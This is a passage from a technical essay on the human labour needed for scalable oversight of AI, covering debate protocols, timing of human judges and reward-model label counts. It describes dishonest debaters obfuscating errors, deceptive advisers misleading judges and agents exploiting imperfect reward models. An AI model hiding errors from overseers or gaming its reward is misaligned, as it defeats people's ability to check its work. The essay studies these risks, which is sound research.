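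Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that this problem emerged naturally in the earlier experiments on debate, and conclude that debaters are likely to drift towards obfuscation in some settings. Cross-examination avoids the problem, but for a large software change the proponent would have to document how and why every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism in advance.

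### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose dividing the work differently. One debater, the prover, defends an answer, and its opponent, the estimator, only estimates how likely each claim is to be true, so it no longer has to find the error.

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives its own probability for the answer. The prover earns a small reward, which is larger on average the more the estimate favours its answer.
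2. The prover says whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, and the rules work out what they imply for the original claim. The prover gains if this differs from the earlier estimate in the direction it predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
4. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debate continues from there.
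5. At the bottom, a person answers the last question. The prover gains if the estimator's probability was wrong in the direction it predicted.

Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into 16 subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 1 in 16 chance of being false. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 1/16. If the prover hides the error the same way in the next round, the estimate is off by at most 1/256. The prover can't show that the estimator made a serious mistake, so the prover earns almost no reward.

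Code review works similarly. A reviewer often can't find a bug by reading, but can tell from the code's structure where bugs are likely and ask for tests there. If the programmer can't supply enough tests, the reviewer can judge that the code is unlikely to work, even without identifying a bug.

A dishonest estimator could use the same strategy against an honest prover. Suppose a conclusion needs all 16 of its subclaims to be true, and they are. The estimator claims that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false. Each estimate is then off by only 1/16, but together they imply that the conclusion is certainly false. The prover can expose only a small mistake in any one estimate.

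The protocol therefore works only for stable arguments. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever the chance of error on each subclaim is at most ε, the chance of error in the conclusion is at most ρ × ε. In the example, a 1/16 chance of error on each subclaim made the conclusion certain to be wrong, so ρ is 16. If a conclusion depends on what most studies find, and two thirds of the studies support it, ρ is only 4, because a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to change the majority.

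This definition of stability replaced one based on conditional probabilities, which had led to an error in the main theorem of the paper's 2025 version. Three of the co-authors, Chen, Li and Xun, found the error and corrected it in the July 2026 version.

The corrected theorem guarantees an honest prover with a stable argument of depth *d* an average payoff of at least

1/ρ^(d+1)

A prover that always answers wrongly gets almost nothing on average if the estimator has enough computing power. With ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, the margin between this prover and one that answers correctly is about 1/256, on a scale where the final judgment is worth up to 1. With ρ = 16, the margin is about 1/65,536.

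Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer from this that training needs about ρ^*d* debates to get a useful signal, which is 64 when ρ is 4. It would need 4,096 if the opponent guessed at each level of a width-16 tree. But their analysis assumes that the person at the bottom always gives the same answer, and a small margin is very sensitive to noise. Suppose 80% of people would say yes to the last question and the estimator correctly outputs 0.8. The payoff still varies by about 0.4 from one debate to the next, depending on who judges. Averaging that variation down to 1/256 takes about 10,500 debates, and getting it down to 1/65,536 takes almost 700 million.

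The estimator has to represent every combination of true and false subclaims, so the bound on its compute grows as 2^(3*w*) for splits of width *w*. This factor is 64 at width 2 and about 280 trillion at width 16. The guarantee also holds only on average over questions, and it assumes that the estimator has time to adapt to the prover. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend training the estimator several times for each update to the prover.

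An unstable argument loses even if it is correct, because the protocol can't distinguish it from an obfuscated one. Rejecting a correct argument is safer than accepting an obfuscated one, but this rule excludes exact reasoning, where one wrong line ruins the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove exact claims in Lean and leave uncertain claims to debate. For the 4,096-step analysis, software could check the arithmetic while the debate dealt with questions such as whether a source is reliable.

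### Choosing subclaims by weight

Li and colleagues have since designed a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. It goes back to using a proponent and an opponent. The opponent again chooses where to look, but doesn't need to know where the error is.

1. The proponent splits its claim into subclaims and says which are true. A rule that everyone agreed on in advance, such as a majority vote, must turn those answers into the proponent's claim. If it doesn't, the proponent loses.
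2. The opponent calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to wrong answers. If the result is above an agreed limit ρ, the proponent loses immediately.
3. Otherwise the opponent picks one subclaim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim.
4. At the bottom, a person judges a single claim. The proponent wins if the person agrees with its answer.

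The measure in step 2 is fractional block sensitivity. A block is any group of subclaims for which reversing all the answers would change the conclusion. The opponent gives each subclaim a weight of zero or more, so that the weights in every block add up to at least 1. The smallest possible total weight is the fractional block sensitivity, which is the same as ρ in prover-estimator debate. The opponent picks each subclaim with probability proportional to its weight.

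If a claim is split into 16 subclaims that must all be true, each subclaim is a block by itself and needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 16. If the conclusion needs only 10 true subclaims and the proponent claims 12, any three of those 12 form a block, so a weight of 1/3 on each is enough and ρ is 12/3 = 4. If the proponent claims exactly 10, ρ rises to 10, because the argument fails if any one of them is false. Li and colleagues make the same point with a claim about the majority of 99 papers. A proponent that claims 50 supporting papers forces the opponent to check all 50, whereas one that claims two thirds of the papers gives the opponent about a 1 in 4 chance of picking a false one.

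The proof that this catches errors is short. If the proponent's conclusion is wrong, some of its answers to the subclaims must be wrong, and correcting all of them would change the conclusion. The wrong answers therefore form a block, and their weights add up to at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ. The opponent picks one of them with a probability of at least 1/ρ. The same holds at each of the *d* levels, so a false claim reaches the judge with a probability of at least

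ρ^(−d)

One debate is usually not enough, and the number needed depends heavily on ρ. To catch an error with 95% probability in a tree of width 16:

| Depth | Bottom claims | Debates if ρ = 4 | Debates if ρ = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4,096 | 191 | about 12,270 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 766 | about 196,000 |
| 5 | about 1 million | about 3,070 | about 3.1 million |
| 6 | about 17 million | about 12,270 | about 50 million |

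With ρ = 4, the number of debates grows with the square root of the number of bottom claims, so an analysis 16 times as long takes four times as many debates. With ρ = 16, debate takes more work than checking every bottom claim once. At depth 3 it takes 12,270 debates, about three times the 4,096 claims, because random picks often land on the same claim again. When every step has to be right, the shape of the tree makes no difference. For example, a tree of width 2 and depth 12 has ρ = 2, and 2^12 is also 4,096.

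Unlike prover-estimator debate, this protocol has a guarantee that holds for every individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Both protocols push the proponent to give more evidence than the conclusion needs, which makes arguments longer but easier to check.

### Noise and fragility together

Li and colleagues assume that the human judge never makes a mistake. If judges reject a true claim 5% of the time, an honest proponent would lose nine or ten of 191 debates, so the developer can't reject an answer after a single loss. The developer could compare loss rates instead, but an honest proponent loses 5% of debates and a dishonest one may lose only 6.4%. Telling them apart with 95% reliability would take about 2,900 debates, or 98 hours of judging.

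Repeating only the judgments that go against the proponent takes less labour. If six more people judge each of those nine or ten claims and the majority decides, the total is about 250 judgments, or a little over eight hours. This works because the errors are random. But if a claim misleads most people, the extra judges will usually confirm the mistake, and a dishonest opponent can pick that claim every time.

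The developer can take that choice away from the opponent by having software make the picks at random. The software could also calculate the weights, because they depend only on the agreed rule and the proponent's answers. In the example with ρ = 4, the picks at depth 3 are spread evenly over 12 × 12 × 12 = 1,728 bottom claims. If one of those claims misleads people, there is about a 10% chance that it comes up at least once in 191 debates. Honest proponents would still occasionally lose because of that claim, but they would no longer lose every time.

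### Questions for people and questions for models

Not all of these judgments have to come from people, because the debaters can answer many of the questions by predicting what people would say. In the 2023 stochastic protocol, people supply only the 20 million samples on the disputed step. The protocol's bound also has each debater draw about 56 million samples for every step of a 4,096-step argument, or about 229 billion in total, but these are all predictions. A model that can state a probability directly wouldn't need to draw them one by one.

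The same division applies to fragile arguments. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol that can learn about human judgment only by asking questions can do much better than theirs. To be right with probability 1 − ε, the checking side needs at least (1 − 2ε) × ρ^*d* answers. At depth 3 and 95% reliability, that is 58 answers when ρ is 4 and 3,687 when ρ is 16. An error could be in so many places that a checker who asked fewer questions would usually get the same answers whether or not the error was there.

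But this bound treats the opponent and the judge as a single checker, so it counts the opponent's predictions along with the judge's questions. It is a limit on their combined work and says little about human labour. If the opponent predicts people well, it can go through the 191 bottom claims by itself and bring the judge only one that it expects a person to reject. For the tree of width 16 and depth 3:

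| Method | Answers that models predict | Judgments by people |
|---|---|---|
| Direct review | 0 | 4,096 |
| Weighted choice, ρ = 4, a person judges every debate | 0 on the checking side | 191 |
| Weighted choice, ρ = 4, the opponent screens the claims | 191 | 1 |
| Weighted choice, ρ = 16, a person judges every debate | 0 on the checking side | about 12,270 |
| Weighted choice, ρ = 16, the opponent screens the claims | about 12,270 | 1 |
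| Cross-examination | up to 4,096 | 1 |

The table leaves out judgments repeated to reduce noise. With screening, fragile arguments mostly add computing, and a developer may accept 12,270 predictions to save 400 hours of human work. But at depth 6, 50 million predictions per question would strain any budget, so fragility still limits how deep debates can go.

Screening also depends on how well the opponent predicts people's judgments. If it is wrong about 2% of claims, it will wrongly flag about four of the 191 on a typical question. The developer would then need to let it bring perhaps five claims to the judge instead of one, which takes ten minutes instead of two. False claims that the opponent wrongly passes are a bigger problem, because they never reach a person and the results don't show them. To estimate how often this happens, the developer has to pay people to judge a random sample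 of the claims it passed.

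## How long one judgment takes

Most estimates so far for the 4,096-step analysis assume that *t*, the time per judgment in the cost equation, is two minutes. Experiments with human judges are the best evidence on how long a judgment actually takes, but most of them report accuracy in detail and give little information about time.

### Judging a story without reading it

Several of these experiments use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about short stories of around 5,000 words. Anthropic estimates that reading one story takes 15 to 30 minutes. The debaters can read the story, but the judge sees only parts of it or has very little time to read it. This setup imitates a supervisor who knows less than the AI.

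In 2022 Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues tested very short debates in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* and a two-turn sequel. Judges had 90 seconds with the full story as well as the debaters' arguments, and debate did not significantly improve their accuracy. The judges may have learned more from skimming the story than from the arguments, and the debaters never had to defend their arguments for long.

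In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), debates ran until the judge was ready to decide. Nineteen people at New York University, 12 of them students on its debating team, took turns as debaters and judges. The judge saw only the passages the debaters quoted, and could question both debaters after every round. Each debater could write up to 750 characters per round, including up to 250 of quotation.

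For comparison, the same people judged consultancies, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies.

Michael and colleagues paid the judges by the hour but report neither the rate nor the minutes per debate. A session contained about 1,000 words, which would take three to six minutes to read at the speed people read the stories. Judging took longer, because judges also wrote questions and returned to the debate whenever the next turn was ready. In one published transcript, the judge came back after about a week and admitted overlooking evidence that both debaters had mentioned.

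The paper also measures how much a judge learned per round. If a judge's probability for the correct answer goes from *p*₀ to *p*₁, the gain is log₂(*p*₁/*p*₀) bits. Going from 50% to certainty gains one bit, while going from 50% to 25% loses one. Judges gained 0.09 bits per round in debates and 0.01 in consultancies. (The bits in the theorems on debate count what a judge reads, which is a different quantity.)

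At 0.09 bits per round, a judge gains about 0.24 bits over a debate of 2.7 rounds. A judge who was right 84% of the time and always reported 84% confidence would gain 0.37 bits. The actual judges probably gained less because they were too sure of some wrong answers. When they were at least 95% confident, they were right 88% of the time.

Some judges also stopped too soon. In a third of the wrong verdicts (about eight of 24), the judge had decided after a single round or immediately after switching sides, which gave the debaters no chance to respond. If one more round had corrected all of these errors, accuracy would have been about 90%, so a few extra minutes on those debates might have been worthwhile.

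The debaters' skill also affects how long a judgment takes. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debates took 3.8 rounds and judges were right 78% of the time, no better than the 80% with a single GPT-4 adviser. About a third of the text that GPT-4 quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, so judges spent time rereading the same evidence. Later models argued better. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues found that human judges answered 88% of QuALITY questions correctly with AI debaters, compared with 60% without a debate.

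### Judging claims about science and health

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest timing. Its judges decided whether claims about COVID-19 were true, such as whether homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. Half of the judges held mainstream views about the pandemic, and half were sceptical about vaccines and masks. Each judge gave a first verdict, read three rounds of debate between two copies of GPT-4o, wrote a comment or question in every round, and then gave a final verdict with a written reason.

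A debate session took about 11 minutes on average, and a consultancy session took about as long. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies.

The difference of 10 points between the final figures probably overstates the benefit of debate. Rahman and colleagues first ran the consultancies with 68 people, then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore selected for skill and already had practice at the task. The rise from these judges' own first verdicts is a fairer measure.

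Finding the judges took longer than the judging. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 people to find enough with clear views on both sides. At the median of 9.5 minutes per person, the survey took roughly 103 hours, compared with 82 hours for all 448 debates. The survey time belongs in the equation's *F* term, and a larger project could spread it over many more judgments.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study with a newer debater, Claude Opus 4.5. Each of 507 people recruited online judged one question about a scientific or technical development, for example whether researchers had achieved controlled nuclear fusion. The judge read a finished transcript of a three-round debate. Each debater was limited to 100 words per round to hold the judge's attention.

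Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy. The debate judges started below the 50% expected from guessing because about half of them held a mistaken belief about the general topic. Just under half of their 16-point gain was above that 50% level.

Carro and colleagues report average pay of £16.93 an hour for the debates, but not how long a judgment took. The transcript alone would take two to four minutes to read. They recruited about 690 people to get 507 usable responses, partly because some failed an attention check or finished suspiciously fast. At that rate, a developer would pay for about 1.4 judgments for every one kept.

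Extra judges helped when they voted separately. Groups of three who had read the same debate were right 62.5% of the time by majority vote, and 65.3% when more confident judges' votes counted for more. In another condition, two to four people discussed the debate for three to ten minutes before giving a final answer. The discussion did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% afterwards.

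### Accuracy gained per human hour

If a person is right with probability a₀ without a debate and a₁ with one, and a debate takes *t* hours to judge, then

accuracy gained per hour = (a₁ − a₀) / t

For Rahman and colleagues' debates, a₁ − a₀ is 6.9 percentage points and *t* is 11 minutes (0.183 hours), which gives about 38 points per hour. A judge gets through 5.5 debates an hour and reaches 0.38 more correct verdicts than without the debates. One extra correct verdict takes about 2.7 hours of judging, or six hours if the whole screening survey is included. These figures slightly understate the benefit because the 11 minutes include the first, unaided verdict.

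This measure doesn't show whether the developer could have used the same hours better. The obvious alternative is to skip the debate and ask more people. If their errors are independent, the number of people needed for a reliable majority falls steeply as individual accuracy rises:

| Study and condition | Accuracy of one judge | Judgments for a majority that is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
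| Khan and colleagues, debate | 88% | 3 |
| Michael and colleagues, debate | 84% | 5 |
| Michael and colleagues, single adviser | 74% | 11 |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 70.1% | 15 |
| Rahman and colleagues, before the debate | 63.2% | 37 |
| Khan and colleagues, no debate | 60% | about 67 |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 57.6% | about 115 |
| Carro and colleagues, before the debate | 41.3% | no number is enough |

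On the COVID-19 claims, 15 debates at 11 minutes each take 165 minutes. Asking 37 people without a debate takes the same time if each spends about four and a half minutes. If an unaided verdict takes only one minute, debate takes more time to reach 95%.

Judges' errors probably aren't independent here, since people who distrust vaccines tend to misjudge the same claims. A debate might correct a shared mistake that extra votes can't, because it gives the judge an argument against the mistake. In Carro and colleagues' study, judges who started with a mistaken general belief went from 20% to 44% accuracy, a large improvement that still left most of them wrong.

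A developer can also keep only the confident verdicts. Among Carro and colleagues' judges who reported at least 85 out of 100 confidence after a debate, 75% were right, but they made up only 27.6% of the sample. Getting one such verdict therefore takes about 3.6 judgments. By the table's arithmetic, a majority vote among confident verdicts would still need fewer judgments in total than a majority vote among all verdicts, as long as enough people were confident about each question.

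### A person with an unreliable assistant

A method that needs less labour is to give the person an AI assistant and let them question it however they like. Anthropic tested this in 2022 with a chat model that often made mistakes. People answered questions about stories from the QuALITY dataset, with or without the assistant. They had five minutes per question, which was too little time to read the story. Each question had four possible answers, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

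| | QuALITY, five-minute limit | MMLU, exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 48.6% | 57.2% |
| Model alone, best method | 66.9% | 65.6% |
| Person with model | 76.8% | 75.4% |
| Four people with model, weighted vote | 86.0% | 78.0% |

The gain on QuALITY was 28 points. Even if we count the whole five minutes, that is about 340 points per hour, nine times the figure for the COVID-19 debates. At the minimum pay of $20 an hour, one answer cost about $1.67. There are no times for the MMLU questions, where conversations averaged 10.9 turns, compared with 6.3 on QuALITY.

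Participants got the most from the assistant by using it to find things they could check, which was a rough form of cross-examination without a second AI. On QuALITY, they asked it for quotations and looked them up in the story. On MMLU, they asked for separate facts before mentioning the question, or reset the conversation and asked again to see whether the answer changed.

The assistant's gain per hour was nine times that of debate, but this does not make it nine times better, because the tasks were different and the study was small. The results for each task include only four participants, who saw the right answer after every question. More importantly, the assistant was trying to help, whereas the adviser in Michael and colleagues' consultancies may be arguing for the wrong answer. Human advisers who did so deceived the judge 40% of the time. A developer who trusts that the assistant's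 errors are honest mistakes can save a lot of labour by using it, but debate is meant for cases where that trust is in doubt.

Choosing the right person could matter as much as the method. Anthropic excluded one participant per task from its results because they did far better than the rest. The participant excluded from QuALITY, apparently a gifted speed-reader, scored 89% without help, which was higher than the others' average with the assistant. The top two judges in Michael and colleagues' study made no errors in 36 debates. Testing candidates adds to *F*, but it can reduce both *r* and *t* for as long as the people selected stay.

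For texts this short, reading the whole story is also a strong alternative to debate and assistance. Michael and colleagues cite 89% accuracy on the harder QuALITY questions for people who read without a time limit. Each person took perhaps 15 to 30 minutes, about as long as four assisted people spent in total to reach 86% on the questions in Anthropic's study. Debate and assistance need to be tested on much longer material to show that they are worth using.

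### What specialist review costs

The best figures on unaided review of professional work come from GDPval, where grading took 27% as long as doing the task. Each review cost $86, which implies a wage of about $47 an hour. If grading a 40-hour project also took 27% as long as doing it, one review would take nearly 11 hours and cost about $510.

That extrapolation is weak because researchers have seldom timed people on tasks of that length. METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete, reported in January 2026 that only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and the rest had estimates. These times are for doing the tasks, and how long it takes to judge someone else's attempt is also unknown.

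Familiarity makes a large difference to how long even routine checks take. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied the review of cases in which a court may rule against a defendant who hasn't responded. Court staff usually spend about four minutes on a case. The researchers allowed their inexperienced participants ten minutes, based on the average in a pilot. When time ran out, the system recorded every unfinished requirement as satisfied. A developer who limits judging time should instead record unfinished checks as missing, so that slow judgments don't become approvals.

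Specialists' higher pay widens the cost gap between a lay judgment and a specialist one. At $20 an hour, a two-minute check by a layperson costs 67 cents. If a specialist on $47 an hour needs 20 minutes for the same step, it costs nearly $16, or about 24 times as much. Debate is attractive partly because it might let people without specialist knowledge judge specialist work. All the judges in the debate experiments were non-experts, but they judged questions about short stories or single factual claims, and each question had a known answer.

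### Do the minutes stay flat as tasks grow?

In the theorems, the number of human judgments stays constant as a task gets longer. Total human time stays constant only if the time per judgment does too, and none of these experiments tests that. QuALITY stories are all of similar length. Rahman and colleagues fixed the number of rounds, and Carro and colleagues fixed the number of words as well. When debate length is fixed, a harder question can't lengthen the transcript, so much of the difficulty lowers accuracy instead, and more repeats are needed.

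Judges in these experiments read the whole exchange. A debate that halves the dispute each round needs 12 rounds for 4,096 steps. If each round contains 250 words, close to the limit in Michael and colleagues' debates, and the judge reads 200 words a minute, reading the transcript takes 15 minutes before the two-minute check begins. Reading time grows slowly, since an analysis 64 times as long adds only six rounds. Under cross-examination, the judge can skip the transcript and read only the disputed step and the entries it uses.

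Background is harder to keep small. To judge whether a revenue figure comes from the right line of the accounts, a person may need to know how the company divides its business and which accounting rules apply. If judges need background that takes even 1% as long to learn as reviewing the whole analysis, the time per judgment grows in proportion to length:

| Steps | Direct review | Check alone | Check and full transcript | Check and 1% background |
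|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2.1 hours | 2 minutes | 9.5 minutes | 3.3 minutes |
| 4,096 | 137 hours | 2 minutes | 17 minutes | 84 minutes |
| 262,144 | 8,738 hours | 2 minutes | 25 minutes | 87 hours |

In the last column, debate still takes only about a hundredth of the time of direct review, but one judgment on the largest analysis takes more than two working weeks. The experiments can't show which column is realistic. Michael and colleagues' debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, or fewer than 1,000 characters. If a novel 20 times as long needed the same number of quotations, the judge would have the same amount to read. If it needed the same 3.5%, the judge would have to read about 3,500 words of quotations, which would take more than 15 minutes.

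Debate also increases the time spent learning background per judgment, because it requires so few judgments. Someone who reviews all 4,096 steps learns the background once for all of them, while a judge who rules on a single step must learn it for that step alone. If learning the background takes 30 minutes, each judgment takes 32 minutes instead of two, and 1,000 analyses take 533 hours instead of 33. As with decomposition, giving one person related work reduces the average, to five minutes each for ten disputes about the same company.

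The steps that reach a judge are also unlikely to be typical. As debaters improve, the proponent will stop making easily exposed mistakes, and an opponent with no real error to attack will choose whichever step looks most doubtful. These disputed steps will probably take longer to judge than the average step and be more likely to need a specialist. Timing people on randomly chosen steps will therefore tend to underestimate *t*, so developers should time them on steps that debaters have disputed.

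## How many training examples people must label

Even if each debate needs only one human judgment, training may involve a million debates, and judging them all at two minutes each would take about 33,300 hours, or nearly 17 years of one person's full-time work. If people judged one debate in a hundred and a judge model decided the rest, the human judging would take about 333 hours. Since *j* is already 1, most of the remaining time savings must come from lowering *f*, the share of episodes that people label.

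*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) asked whether a model that received a reward on a random 10% of episodes could learn nearly as quickly as one that received it every time. A year later, researchers trained game-playing agents with human feedback on less than 1% of their behaviour. People can label such a small share because a judge model needs a fixed number of labels to become accurate, however many episodes it then judges. If it needs 10,000 labels, the labelled share *f* is 1% in a run of a million episodes and 0.1% in a run of ten million. At two minutes per label, people spend 333 hours in either case.

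### Training a model to predict human decisions

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught simulated robots and Atari players from human comparisons. Three processes ran at the same time:

1. The agent acted, and a learning algorithm adjusted it to increase the reward that a reward model predicted.
2. The system picked pairs of video clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and a person chose the better clip. The person could also call the clips equally good or impossible to compare.
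3. The reward model trained on all the comparisons so far.

The reward model gives each clip a score *r*, and the difference between two scores predicts what a person would choose:

P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If clip A scores one point higher than clip B, the model predicts that 73% of people would prefer clip A. If it scores three points higher, the prediction rises to 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The reward model can then score any number of new clips without human help. Christiano, Leike and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because raters make some careless mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

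A developer can also train a judge model for debate on human decisions. The model reads a debate and estimates the probability that a person would declare the first debater the winner. The human predictor in amplification learns from human decisions too, but it writes subquestions and answers instead of giving a score.

### Labels needed for a given error

Suppose a developer has *H* candidate judge models and wants one that disagrees with people on at most a share *e* of debates. If one candidate matches people perfectly, the developer can discard every candidate that gets a label wrong. A candidate with an error rate above *e* gets through *n* random labels with a probability of at most (1 − e)^n. To be 95% sure that no such candidate is left, the developer needs about

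n = ln(20H) / e

When no candidate is perfect, every one of them gets some labels wrong, so the developer has to compare estimated error rates. As with repeated judgments on a single step, halving the uncertainty takes four times as many labels. To get within *e* of the best candidate's error rate, the developer needs about

n = 2 ln(40H) / e²

With a million candidates and two minutes per label, the two formulas give:

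| Acceptable error *e* | Labels if one candidate is perfect | Hours | Labels if none is perfect | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 169 | 6 | 3,501 | 117 |
| 5% | 337 | 11 | 14,004 | 467 |
| 1% | 1,682 | 56 | about 350,000 | 11,670 |

These are worst-case guarantees, and a pretrained language model may need far fewer labels. The difference between growth with 1/*e* and growth with 1/*e*² still applies in practice.

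Human judgment usually belongs in the 1/*e*² columns, because no model can always predict verdicts on which people disagree. GDPval's expert graders agreed with each other 71% of the time. If there are only two possible verdicts, even the best possible model would then match a single grader at most 82% of the time.

Harder tasks make labels noisier. If people make random mistakes and are right with probability *a*, the number of labels needed grows in proportion to 1/(2a − 1)². A fall in accuracy from 90% to 70% quadruples the number of labels needed. If each label also takes five times as long, total labelling time rises twentyfold. More labels will not correct mistakes that people share, because the judge model learns those too. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that people can give poor feedback on examples that are hard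 to evaluate, even when they have perfect information and extra time.

People must also label more examples when the analysis contains more kinds of step. If there are ten kinds and the judge model needs a separate rule for each, there are *H*^10 combinations of rules to choose from. With a million candidates per rule, by the second formula, ten rules need about eight times as many labels as a single rule would.

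An analysis's length matters most when a debater can choose which step to dispute, because a single misjudged step can defeat a correct analysis. To keep the expected number of misjudged steps among the 4,096 at 0.1, the judge model's error rate must be about 1 in 41,000. Even the more favourable formula then requires about 689,000 labels, or 23,000 hours of work. An analysis four times as long would need four times as many labels under the first formula and 16 times as many under the second. Labelling randomly chosen steps is therefore a poor way to make a judge model robust, and a developer would do better to look for the steps the model gets wrong.

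### Label counts since 2017

Christiano, Leike and colleagues used 700 human comparisons for each robotics task and 5,500 for each Atari game. Each comparison took three to five seconds, so a task needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. If each comparison had taken two minutes, the 5,500 for an Atari game would have taken 183 hours. On the robotics tasks, 700 labels gave results almost as good as training on the true reward. A simulated robot also learned to do backflips, a task with no existing reward function, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour.

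*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applied the method to text, working in batches. People compared summaries from several sources, including the current model. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons, then trained the summariser against it. They could then repeat the process with summaries from the improved model.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on InstructGPT, used 33,207 prompts to train its reward model. For each prompt, labellers ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking of four answers contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the reward model trained on between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. Those pairs provide less information than the same number of separate comparisons, because misreading one answer affects every pair that includes that answer.

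In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems. Labellers marked each step as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and training used the labels only up to the first mistake. The reward model trained on these labels scored each solution by multiplying its estimated probabilities that each step was correct. When it chose the best of many solutions to each test problem, it chose a correct one for 78.2% of the problems. At two minutes per label, 800,000 labels would take about 26,700 hours, and they would cover every step of only 195 analyses of 4,096 steps each.

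The number of labels rose more than a hundredfold between the Atari games and the mathematics project. The later projects also aimed at much broader abilities and asked people for different kinds of decisions, so this increase doesn't measure how the number of labels grows with difficulty.

### Choosing what to label

In simple cases, choosing examples well can save a lot of labour. Suppose a company counts as risky if its debt exceeds some share of its revenue, and the developer wants to learn that limit. Labelling random companies narrows it down slowly. If the developer instead always asks about a company in the middle of the remaining range, each label halves the range, so ten labels are enough to tell a thousand possible limits apart. For a case like this, MIT's course notes *Growing or Compressing Datasets* give the error after *n* labels as falling with 1/*n* if the examples are random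 and with 2^−*n* if they are chosen.

Lightman and colleagues found that choosing which mathematics solutions to label made training 2.6 times as data-efficient. A small reward model scored 1,000 solutions per problem, and the researchers mostly selected solutions that it rated highly but whose final answer was wrong. Barring occasional grading errors, each of these contained a step that the small model had misjudged. A large reward model provided the labels, because repeating the experiment with people would have cost too much.

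The gain would probably be smaller for the 4,096-step analysis, where nobody has a correct final answer to compare against. Lightman and colleagues also tried retraining the selecting model as labels came in, but this was unstable and brought no improvement. Earlier, Christiano, Leike and colleagues chose clips on which several reward models disagreed, and on some tasks this worked worse than choosing at random.

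Google Research (2025) published a report on cutting training data by a factor of up to 10,000. A blog post that summarises the report under the same title, *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (2025), describes the procedure:

1. A language model gives every example in a large collection a first label.
2. Software groups similar examples and finds places where the positive and negative labels overlap.
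3. Experts label only those confusing examples.
4. The model trains on the expert labels, and the process repeats until the model's agreement with the experts stops improving.

Experts supplied between 250 and 450 labels over five or six rounds. At 20 minutes each, 450 labels would take 150 hours, so a developer could afford to hire excellent specialists. But the figure of 10,000 is the largest reduction, and it applies to sorting examples into two classes, a much narrower job than judging arguments on any subject. The method also sends experts examples where the first model's labels overlap, which suggests that it can't reliably tell the classes apart. If that model confidently mislabels a whole group, its labels there don't overlap, and experts may never see an example from the group. Experts should therefore spend some of their time labelling examples chosen at random.

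### Why labelling continues during training

A reward model learns from behaviour that people have labelled, but the agent's behaviour changes during training. When Christiano, Leike and colleagues collected labels only at the start, the reward model for Pong sometimes learned only part of what people wanted. The agent then learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the rallies went on endlessly.

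*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens as a model trains against an imperfect reward model. A large "gold" reward model labelled the comparisons in place of people, smaller reward models learned from those labels, and language models then trained to score well on the smaller reward models. The gold score rose at first, but overoptimisation eventually set in, meaning that the gold score fell while the smaller reward model's score kept rising.

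The amount of training appears in their formulas as *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far a model's outputs have moved from those of the original model. For the simplest method, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the true reward is

R = d(α − βd)

Here α reflects how useful the reward model is at first, and β how quickly its errors take over. The reward is highest at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. Choosing among more answers makes the result worse. Reinforcement learning follows a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d.

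More labels raised the peak gold score and reduced overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference. Researchers who run a pilot with 1,000 labels could therefore conclude that the method fails when it only needs more data.

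*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that overoptimisation also occurs in methods that train the language model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning accurately described the overoptimisation in these methods too. GPT-4 judged which answers were better in those tests.

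Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one, in which the improvement over the original model grows roughly in proportion to

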